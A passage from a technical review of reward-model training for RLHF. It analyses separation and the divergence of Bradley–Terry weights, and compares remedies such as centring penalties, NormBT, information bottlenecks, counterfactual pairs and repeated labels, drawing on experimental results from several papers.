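| New prompts, same response models (τ) | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| Same prompts, new response models (τ) | 0.620 | 0.640 | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| New prompts, new response models (τ) | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

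The gains from the penalty were small but consistent at this size. For the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, they were below 0.002 on all four sets. Switching to new response models caused losses far larger than the penalty's gains.

Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. Both learned rewards kept rising. The gold reward rose throughout training with the penalised model, but levelled off in the second half with the plain one.

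A further test used 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models and Skywork, a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. RM-Bench divides its comparisons into easy, normal and hard.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

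The penalty barely changes overall accuracy, but it lowers accuracy on easy comparisons and raises it on hard ones. This may be an improvement, since Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard comparisons is the better predictor of how well the resulting policy does. The test is not perfectly controlled, because the model with λ = 0 is the checkpoint that Skywork's developers released, and its training may have differed in other ways.

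Policies trained on these rewards differed most in length. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the average response length was 2,180 with the plain reward model, close to the 2,247 before reinforcement learning, and 1,337 with the penalised model at λ = 0.001. The length-adjusted win rate was 9.02% with the penalty and 8.41% without it. This gain of 0.6 percentage points is given in the paper's abstract as a 7% increase, which is the relative change.

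### What centring the rewards can restrain

Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the rewards of the preferred and rejected outputs in a pair. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gaps, r⁺ − r⁻, while the penalty on a batch's mean reward depends only on the midpoints, (r⁺ + r⁻)/2. If the network raises r⁺ and lowers r⁻ by the same amount, the loss falls and the penalty doesn't change. A network that can do this on separable pairs has no finite optimum, with or without the penalty.

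With fixed features, whether the penalty keeps the weights finite depends on where the origin of the feature space lies. In the running example, suppose the rejected answer in every pair has φ = (0, 0), so its reward is 0 under any weights. At w = (8, 8), every preferred answer has a reward of 8, so the mean reward is 4 and the penalty is 16λ. Every separating direction raises the mean, so the penalty keeps the weights finite here. But if the model also has a constant term, as many reward models do, it can subtract 4 from every reward. The rewards become 4 and −4, all margins are still 8, and the penalty on the full batch is zero. The weights then diverge as before.

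Random batches change this slightly. If a batch contains B independently drawn pairs, the expected charge is

λ[(average midpoint)² + (variance of the midpoints)/B]

The second term remains even if a constant removes the first. If the midpoints must spread out as the gaps grow, this term can produce a finite optimum, though a very distant one. Suppose every pair has the same gap and the standard deviation of the midpoints is half that gap. With λ = 0.001 and B = 128, as in the experiments, the optimal gap is about 10, and the model then gives each observed choice a probability of 99.996%. If the network can hold its midpoints constant, this term does not limit the gaps.

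Hong and colleagues argue that the penalty restrains outliers because its gradient is proportional to each output's own reward. But the penalty they define is the square of the batch's mean reward, so its gradient is proportional to that mean and is the same for every output. If one output in a batch of 256 has a reward of 50 and the rest average zero, the mean is only about 0.2, and the gradient for the outlier is about 250 times smaller than their formula implies. Their formula would fit a different penalty, the mean of the squared rewards.

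That penalty would solve the problem, because the sum of r⁺² and r⁻² is always at least half the squared gap, so the penalty rises without limit as the gap grows. With λ = 0.001, the optimal rewards for a separable pair that the model can fit freely are about 2.9 and −2.9, a gap of 5.8.

The same test applies to other ways of centring the rewards. The table assumes separable pairs and a network that can set each output's reward freely.

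| Term added to the Bradley–Terry loss | What it restrains | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mean reward of the batch | Average midpoint | Grow without limit |
| (r⁺ + r⁻)² for each pair | Every midpoint | Grow without limit |
| Mean squared reward | Midpoints and gaps | Stop at a finite size |
| −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻) | Rewards on the wrong side of zero | Grow without limit, and faster |

Hong and colleagues tested the last of these losses, which adds terms that push the rewards of preferred outputs above zero and those of rejected outputs below it. At rewards of 5 and −5, the added terms push the two rewards apart about 150 times as strongly as the Bradley–Terry loss. The combined loss did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on all four held-out sets for every model in their full results, which supports their view that growth in the hidden states is harmful.

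Their other comparisons fit that view less well. The hinge loss, which has finite optima, raised τ on new prompts with new response models by 0.007 for the smallest Llama model but lowered it by 0.019 for the larger Qwen model. The loss that did worst divides the reward gap by √(r⁺² + r⁻²), which removes any incentive for large rewards because the result cannot exceed √2 however large the rewards are. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm of the hidden state carries useful information and needs only a soft restraint. The normalized loss may also have done poorly because it depends on where a pair's rewards lie relative to zero, which preferences do not determine.

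The sum-to-zero penalty may help because it reduces variation in the midpoints, and probably not because it creates a finite optimum. The Bradley–Terry loss does not change when a network adds a function of the prompt to its rewards, but a network that does this may produce hidden states with very different norms for different prompts. The penalty discourages this, and the norms did vary less in the penalised models, including on unfamiliar prompts and responses. RLOO subtracts the reward of another answer to the same prompt, which cancels anything added equally to both rewards, so the penalty must have improved the policy by changing how the model scores answers relative to each other.

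Measurements of effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the hidden states spread, give some support to this explanation. In the plain 8-billion-parameter model, effective rank was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench, while in the penalised model it was between 33 and 34 on both. The plain model had apparently compressed its training data into fewer directions in a way that did not carry over to new data. Since the plain model was the released checkpoint, the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

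### Normalising the distance between two outputs

Growing distances also affect how much each pair contributes to training, because a pair's gradient at the final layer is proportional to the length of d. For the lower layers, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound of the same form, which assumes that outputs with similar hidden states also respond similarly to changes in the network's parameters. In practice, the distance is a good proxy for the whole network's sensitivity to a pair. The correlation was 0.93 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model it rose from 0.68 at first to 0.93 after some training.

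Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ/(‖d‖ + ε)

where μ is a moving average of the distances in recent batches and ε is a small constant. The optimiser treats this weight as fixed, so it cannot reduce the loss by moving the outputs apart. A pair twice as far apart as the average counts half as much. Without the moving average, the accuracy of the Gemma model on RewardBench fell from 73.6% to 67.8%, because the distances drift during training and the effective learning rate drifts with them.

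| Base model and training data | Average, plain | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, plain | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Most of the gain is in reasoning, where a correct and an incorrect program may differ by a single character. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs. Reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points and the average by 1.5 ± 0.6 points. In best-of-n sampling with up to 402 answers, NormBT also selected answers with higher gold scores than the plain loss did.

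NormBT does not restore a finite optimum, because it multiplies each term of the loss by a positive number, and on separable pairs every term still falls as its margin grows. With fixed features, it acts much like repeating some pairs, which changes the path but not the limiting direction. It also makes the path less sensitive to the units of the features. If a developer measures length in units ten times smaller, the length pair in the running example initially gains margin 100 times as fast under plain gradient descent, but only about ten times as fast under NormBT.

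The method assumes that close pairs are hard rather than meaningless. Two nearly identical answers with a randomly chosen winner also have a small d, and NormBT amplifies them just as much. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such pairs are uncommon in their data, because they removed pairs with equal ratings and people annotated or curated most of the data.

Their baselines also test whether a finite optimum helps. Label smoothing at 0.1 gives the loss a finite optimum, but it lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 70.0% for Gemma and from 75.2% to 74.4% for Llama. Normalising the hidden states before the final layer left Gemma's average at 72.3%. This bounds the hidden states as long as the normalisation's own parameters stay fixed, but the final weights can still grow. These models were trained for a single pass over the data, so the lack of a finite optimum had little time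 to do harm.

### Why one pass is different

During the first pass, every update uses a new pair. With plain stochastic gradient descent, each update therefore moves the weights, on average, down the gradient of the expected loss on new pairs. If annotators sometimes choose the worse output, that expected loss can have a finite minimum even though the training sample is separable. In the running example, the minimum is at the true weights, (5, 0), and an update on the length pair is as likely to lower the weight on length as to raise it. From the second pass on, training reuses the same randomly decided label for that pair, and each repetition pushes the weight further in the same direction.

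This adds to the reason Zhu and colleagues gave for training for only one pass. One pass is not always best, though, since gradient flow in the running example did best after 14 passes. The best number depends on the learning rate, and a large model at a high rate may fit individual pairs much sooner. The argument is also weaker when the labels come from a deterministic gold model. If the reward model can represent the gold ranking, new pairs are separable too, so training would keep widening the gaps even with an endless supply of them.

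Learning-rate schedules limit how far the weights move by limiting t, the sum of the step sizes. Xie and colleagues lower the rate along a cosine curve, and Hong and colleagues lower it linearly. Either schedule, if it ends at zero, roughly halves t compared with a constant rate. Because the margin is already growing logarithmically, this reduces it by only about 0.7. The schedules matter more because they end training at a planned point. If a developer instead halved the rate after every pass, training could continue forever without divergence. In the running example, with a rate of 0.1 in the first pass, t would never exceed 0.2 and the weights would never pass (2.89, 0.10).

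Weight decay has almost no effect in such short runs. With AdamW, a coefficient of 0.01 and the schedule that Hong and colleagues used for their 3-billion-parameter models, decay would shrink each weight by about six parts in a million over one pass. Training ends long before the penalty can determine the final weights.

### Whether large reward models reach separation

If a model ranks every training pair correctly, its data are separable. Lower training accuracy does not show that they are inseparable, because training may have stopped before reaching separating parameters. A growing reward gap is weak evidence for or against separability, because rewards start close together and gaps grow at first even if the optimum is finite.

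The growing distances that Hong and colleagues reported are consistent with separation but do not establish it. Their models reached between 81% and 85% accuracy on held-out pairs with familiar prompts and response models. This shows that they had learned much of the gold ranking, but it does not show whether they had fitted every training pair. The overfitting that Zhu and colleagues saw after one or two passes suggests that reward models can start fitting individual choices early, though it does not show a perfect fit either. Soudry and colleagues' image classifier came much closer to a perfect fit, but only after 4,000 passes.

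*OR ELSE* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026), a paper mainly about policy optimisation, describes a small reward model that stayed far from separation. The model was a frozen language model with 1 billion parameters and a trained two-layer head with about a million. The head was trained on 8,000 pairs from a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. After three passes, the model ranked only 60–61% of these pairs correctly, so about two in five observed choices still did not have a positive margin.

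By Cover's count, a linear head on the same 2,048 features could almost never separate 8,000 randomly labelled pairs in general position. The two-layer head is more flexible, and the result does not rule out that longer training would have separated the pairs. Dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the hidden units during training, may also have limited the head's fit. The reward model that Rane and colleagues used for all their policy training was therefore limited by how little it had learned from the pairs, and its reward gaps had not begun to diverge as they could have if it had separated them.

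## 2025 to 2026: choosing features and pairs so that preferences overlap

Separation depends only on the feature differences dᵢ, so a developer can remove it before training starts. The developer can change the features so that fewer weight vectors rank every pair correctly, or add pairs in which the features conflict.

### Removing, merging and bounding features

Dropping features never makes overlapping preferences separable. Neither does compressing them into fewer linear combinations, because any weighting of the combinations is also a weighting of the original features. In the earlier calculation from Candès and Sur's threshold, 10,000 pairs with 4,096 features were almost certainly separable when annotators followed the true reward 78% of the time. With 2,048 of those features, the preferences would almost certainly overlap, provided that the discarded half plays no part in the true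 reward. If annotators follow the true reward 89% of the time, the limit for 10,000 pairs is about 1,850 features, so 2,048 would still be too many for overlap.

The obvious features to drop are those that correlate with the label by accident, such as length, format or the style of the language model that wrote the answer. Without length, the only feature left in the running example is correctness, which differs by 1 in 99 of the pairs and by 0 in the last pair. The weight on correctness still diverges, but the reward model can no longer score a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

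Merging correctness and length into their sum would be the worst choice here, because all 100 differences would equal 1 and the model would reward a unit of length as much as a unit of correctness throughout training. Merging helps when two features measure nearly the same thing and the labels for it conflict. Suppose annotators preferred the answer with more words in one pair and rejected the answer with more bullet points in another. If the features are separate, the weight on words goes to plus infinity and the weight on bullet points goes to minus infinity. If they are merged into one feature, verbosity, the differences are 1 and −1, and the weight is 0.

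Removing a feature that affects preferences gives finite but wrong weights for the features that remain. Suppose annotators put a true weight of 2 on both correctness and completeness, and the answers in every pair differ by one unit in each. If the more correct answer is also more complete in half the pairs, annotators choose the more correct answer 98% of the time in those pairs and 50% in the others, or 74% overall. Correctness then gets a weight of 1.05 in a model without completeness. That weight becomes 2.65 if the more correct answer is also more complete in 90% of the pairs, and 0.19 if this is true in only 10%. Length can also be a real cause of preference, since some users want detail.

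Changing a feature's units cannot remove separation, because the weight can change by the inverse factor. Capping a feature usually doesn't remove it either, but it limits how far the reward extrapolates. In the earlier two-answer example, the padded answer was 6 units long, although no training pair differed in length by more than 1 unit. At t = 100 its reward was 27.41, against 9.20 for the correct answer. If the training answers are at most 1 unit long and the developer caps length at 1 unit, the padded answer's reward falls to 4.57. With more training, the correct answer's lead approaches log 99, or about 4.6, so the padded answer never overtakes it.

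### Target and spoiler features

A developer deciding which features to remove needs to know which ones the reward model uses. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured this for a public reward model with 435 million parameters and its 160,800 training pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 label every text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets. They called the other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, spoilers, meaning features the model might learn by accident.

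They then regressed the rewards on these labels, with a separate constant for each prompt. With two texts per prompt, this is the same as regressing the reward gap on the feature differences, so each coefficient estimates the model's effective weight on a named feature. Training on the pairs raised the harmlessness coefficient from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the eloquence coefficient from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes moved the model towards the targets, but its weight on eloquence was still more than a third of its weight on harmlessness.

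The trained model ranked 26% of its training pairs wrongly, so it had not separated them. Many of these labels may have been close to arbitrary. GPT-4's labels favoured neither text in 73% of the pairs. Among pairs that the reward model misranked both before and after training, GPT-4's labels matched the human choice only 34% of the time.

Revel and colleagues also had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment significantly predicted new errors. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds of an error rose by 13%. Revel and colleagues suggest labelling features when the data are collected, so that developers can balance the spoilers across the targets. These results all depend on GPT-4's labels, some of which changed when a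 different language model did the labelling.

### An information bottleneck

A developer can also let training choose the features and penalize the information they carry. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), does this with a reward model called InfoRM. An encoder turns each output into a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 latent features. The model draws a random value for each feature from the corresponding normal distribution, and a small network, the decoder, converts the values to a reward. The loss is the Bradley–Terry term plus a penalty on the KL divergence between each output's latent distribution and a standard normal distribution.

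If the encoder were fixed, 128 features would reduce the number of randomly labelled pairs at which Cover's count gives even odds of separation from 8,192 to 256. InfoRM trains the encoder, so the count does not apply. The noise is what keeps the optimum finite. Suppose the preferred output has mean m along one latent feature, the rejected output has mean −m, and both have standard deviation s. Some random draws then put the two in the wrong order, and an ever larger decoder weight would make those draws ever more costly. The model can make them rarer only by raising m/s, for which the smallest possible charge on the pair is

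λ log(1 + (m/s)²)

where λ is the coefficient of the KL term. At λ = 0.1, the value that worked best in the experiments, the optimum for such a pair is at m/s of about 1.7. The average margin is then about 11, which implies that annotators almost never disagree. The bottleneck therefore removes the divergence without making the reward gaps small, and any benefit probably comes more from which features it keeps.

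InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate than a standard reward model on RewardBench for each of four base models. On held-out pairs like the training pairs, seven of the eight differences were less than half a point. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, GPT-4 judged that policies trained on the standard reward deteriorated late in training. Policies trained on InfoRM did not deteriorate on helpfulness prompts but declined somewhat on harmlessness prompts.

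For the remaining decline, Miao and colleagues add a separate penalty during reinforcement learning. It charges the policy for outputs whose latent features lie far from those of the model before reinforcement learning, and it counts a deviation more heavily in directions where those outputs varied little. They derive this penalty from the pessimistic estimates described earlier. If the reward is linear in fixed features and the true weights lie within a distance c of the maximum likelihood estimate, measured by the covariance Σ of the feature differences, the lowest plausible reward is

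ŵ·φ − c √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

where ŵ is the estimate. The penalty used in training replaces Σ with the covariance of the earlier model's outputs and measures φ from their average.

The derivation requires a finite estimate, which does not exist when the data are separated. In the running example, Σ has 99 and 1 on its diagonal, so the formula subtracts 0.1c from the correct answer's reward and 6c from the padded one's. If we replace ŵ with the weights at t = 100, c must exceed 3.1 to rank the correct answer higher, and with the weights at t = 10⁶, it must exceed 11. A fixed pessimism penalty eventually becomes too weak if the weights keep growing, as does a fixed KL penalty.

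### Explicit and implicit reward models

Choosing between a separate reward model and direct preference optimisation (DPO) also means choosing features. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models. Explicit models apply a linear layer to the hidden state of the whole output, while implicit models use the policy's log-probabilities, as DPO does. Both can start from the same language model and use the same pairs and loss.

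Their main theorem assumes fixed hidden states, outputs of a single token and training pairs that both models can separate. The part about explicit models uses the result of Soudry and colleagues on the maximum-margin direction to show that, after enough steps of gradient descent, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that the maximum-margin vector ranks correctly. This is useful if the hidden states place outputs with similar meanings close together. In the running example, the maximum-margin vector (1, 1) scores the padded answer higher, so the theorem does not guarantee that the explicit model ranks that pair correctly.

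The part about implicit models needs no maximum-margin argument. With fixed hidden states, the policy has one weight vector per token, and the reward gap between two tokens depends only on how training has changed those two vectors. A training pair changes only the vectors of its own two tokens. Two tokens that never appeared in training therefore keep a reward gap of zero, and the model's accuracy on them stays at 50%. Each token in effect has its own block of features, so 4,096 hidden dimensions and 100,000 tokens give about 410 million features, which also makes separation much easier.

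Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on full outputs with all parameters trained. In one experiment, the preferred outputs expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected outputs expressed disagreement. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked perfectly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. The implicit models reversed the preference on paraphrases because raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another that fits the same context.

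The next table gives average accuracy for six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
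| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better when the wording changed, but implicit ones did better when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. The theorem does not explain this reversal, and Razin and colleagues leave it to future work.

### One pair in which the shorter answer wins

Adding pairs can work even if the features don't change. Suppose an annotator compares two more answers that are equally correct in the running example and picks the shorter. This adds a pair with d = (0, −1) and gives one of the quasi-completely separated datasets considered earlier. The gradients from the two length pairs cancel at w₂ = 0, so the estimated weight on length is 0 and gradient descent from zero never moves it. The weight on correctness grows as before, so the weights now converge in direction to (1, 0), which is the true direction. In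 the two-answer example with β = 1, the optimal policy gave the padded answer a probability of 99.9999% at t = 100 before the extra pair was added. With the extra pair, the probability is 0.01% at t = 1 and even lower later.

The growing weight on correctness does not harm the ranking here, but it will eventually outweigh any fixed penalty that a developer adds for something else. The weight stays finite only if the data include an upset, meaning a comparison in which the less correct response is preferred. If the true weight is 5, upsets occur in 0.7% of comparisons, so it takes 686 comparisons to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Adding a made-up upset would also keep the weight finite, but the size of the weight would then depend on the made-up data.

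A finite estimate for every weight requires overlap in every direction, including combinations of features. Suppose there are two pairs, with d = (2, −1) and d = (−1, 2). Each feature is higher for the preferred response in one pair and lower in the other, yet the weights (1, 1) separate the preferences by giving both pairs a margin of 1. A developer who checks one feature at a time would miss this separation, but the linear programme described earlier would find it.

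The shorter answer also had to win the extra comparison. If that result is a coin toss, the longer answer wins again half the time, and the weight on length still diverges. With eight comparisons of equally correct answers, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 99.2%. Even then the estimated weight is rough, with a standard error of about 0.7 if each side wins four. For an answer 6 units longer than another, the standard error of the reward gap is about 4.2. Reducing that to 1 takes about 144 comparisons.

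### Exceptions that the model memorises

A conflicting pair gives overlap only if the model cannot explain the conflict with some other feature, and large reward models have many features. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much a model's treatment of a pair depends on having trained on it. They trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters separately on 25 random subsets of the same data, with each pair in 20 of the subsets. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models trained on it give to the observed choice, minus the average for the 5 models not trained on it.

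The experiments used two datasets, PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs and answers from 21 language models, and Community, with 137,000 pairs from a single model. The reward models tended to give higher scores to longer and more complex answers in pairs they had not been trained on. When the preferred answer was the simpler one, the reward models usually had to memorise the pair to rank it correctly. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores often had very short preferred answers, some of a single word.

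The maximum-margin direction can produce this pattern. Suppose 100 pairs differ by one unit in length, the longer answer wins 80 of them, and every pair also contains a peculiarity, such as an unusual phrase, that no other pair shares. If each peculiarity is a feature, the pairs are separable. The shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1 has these weights:

| Feature | Weight |
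|---|---|
| Length | 0.59 |
| Peculiarity of each pair that the longer answer won | 0.41 |
| Peculiarity of each pair that the shorter answer won | 1.59 |

The 20 exceptions lower the weight on length without removing it, and the model fits them mainly by their peculiarities. A new pair has no peculiarity that the model has seen before, so the model ranks its answers by length. If the longer and shorter answers each win 50 pairs, the weight on length is 0, although the model still memorises every pair. Balancing a spoiler feature can therefore remove the weight on it even when it doesn't make preferences overlap.

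Verhoeven and colleagues found other shortcuts that came from how the datasets were built. In PRISM, the reward models gave higher scores to the styles of particular language models and memorised pairs in which one of those models lost. In Community, they did worse on unseen pairs from less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. Holding out some language models or user groups for testing would expose such shortcuts, which a random split can hide.

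The models also became most confident about training pairs in which users had expressed a strong preference, but this confidence did not carry over to new pairs of the same kind. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry loss encourages this because widening the gap on an easy pair safely lowers the loss, which is consistent with a loss that keeps falling as margins grow. However, the training objective for PRISM used the strength of users' preferences directly, which may explain part of the effect there. The study reports associations, and its estimates are noisy because there are only five held-out models per pair.

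### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs change one feature and keep the others fixed. A developer could pad an answer without adding content and ask an annotator to compare the two versions. If the developer is confident that the padding has no value, the pair can count as a tie, with half a win for each side. In the running example, ten such ties and the original length pair give the longer answer 6 wins and 5 losses, so the weight on length is log(6/5), or 0.18. The ties penalize only the weight on length, whereas ridge would also shrink the weight on correctness. They also make the reward depend on the developer's judgement, so if users value the extra length, the weight will be too small.

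Pairs that trade one feature against another can correct the direction of the weight vector without producing overlap. If an annotator prefers the correct answer from the two-answer example to the padded one, the feature difference is d = (1, −6). The data are still completely separated, but the shortest vector with margins of at least 1 changes from (1, 1) to (7, 1), which gives the correct answer a reward of 7 and the padded answer 6. This comparison reverses the ranking because it covers a trade-off that the policy will face. A wrong answer with 8 units of padding would still rank above the correct one, with a reward of 8.

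In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a strong public reward model on counterfactual prompts, replacing the prompts in its training pairs with others from the same data. The reward gaps stayed centred near their original values, so the model scored the outputs largely without regard to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because most pairs of outputs appear with only one prompt, and a reward that ignores the prompt can rank all of those pairs correctly.

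Mao and colleagues define the prompt-free part of a reward gap as the number c for which σ(gap − c) averages one half over plausible prompts. At each step they train on the pairs with the smallest prompt-free gaps and return the others to the pool. This changes when and how often they use each existing pair, but adds no evidence about how the same outputs compare under a different prompt.

New labels would add that evidence. A long explanation may beat a one-line definition when the prompt asks for detail, and lose to it when the prompt asks for a single sentence. No reward that ignores the prompt can rank both pairs correctly. Suppose the model has one feature for length and a second that equals length when the prompt asks for detail and zero otherwise. The feature differences, preferred minus rejected, are then (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and the weights (−1, 2) separate them. The weights still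 diverge, but the reward for length now depends on what the user asked for.

### Repeated labels and recorded disagreement

Collecting more labels for the same pair can show that a choice was close. If ten independent annotators compare the two equally correct answers in the running example, the chance that they all agree is 0.2%. If seven prefer the longer answer, the weight on length is log(7/3), or 0.85.

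The benefit of collecting several labels per pair disappears if the developer keeps only the majority's choice, because a seven-to-three split is then recorded as a single win. Suppose ten annotators judge each of the original 100 pairs and the true weight on correctness is 5. With all 1,000 labels, the chance of at least one dissent on each of correctness and length is 99.7%, and both weights are then finite. With only the majority labels, the data would almost certainly be separated again.

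However, labeling the same pairs repeatedly is a poor way to cover many directions. Suppose a developer with 4,096 features can pay for 8,192 labels, and every choice is a coin toss. If each label goes to a different pair in general position, Cover's count gives a 50% chance of overlap. If the developer instead labels 4,096 linearly independent pairs twice each, overlap requires every pair to get one label each way, which has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶. A single pair with two matching labels prevents overlap, because some weight vector gives that pair a positive margin and all the others a margin of zero. Repetition is most useful for rare features, which appear in few other comparisons in the dataset.

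Disagreement can also reflect lasting differences between people. In the PRISM dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues found many politically controversial answers among the pairs on which reward models were only moderately confident, whether or not the models had trained on those pairs. Which answer a user preferred could depend on their views. A single reward function averages over such users, so the finite gap between its rewards for two answers reflects how the group divides rather than what any one person wants.

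Recording who gave each label lets a model learn differences between users, but it can also make the preferences separable again. Suppose one user prefers the longer of two equally correct answers and another user prefers the shorter. With length as the only relevant feature, the labels conflict and the weight is 0. If the developer adds a second feature that equals length for the first user's labels and 0 for the second user's, the feature differences between the preferred and rejected answers become (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and the weights (−1, 2) separate them. To keep both users' weights finite, the dataset needs conflicting choices within each user's labels.
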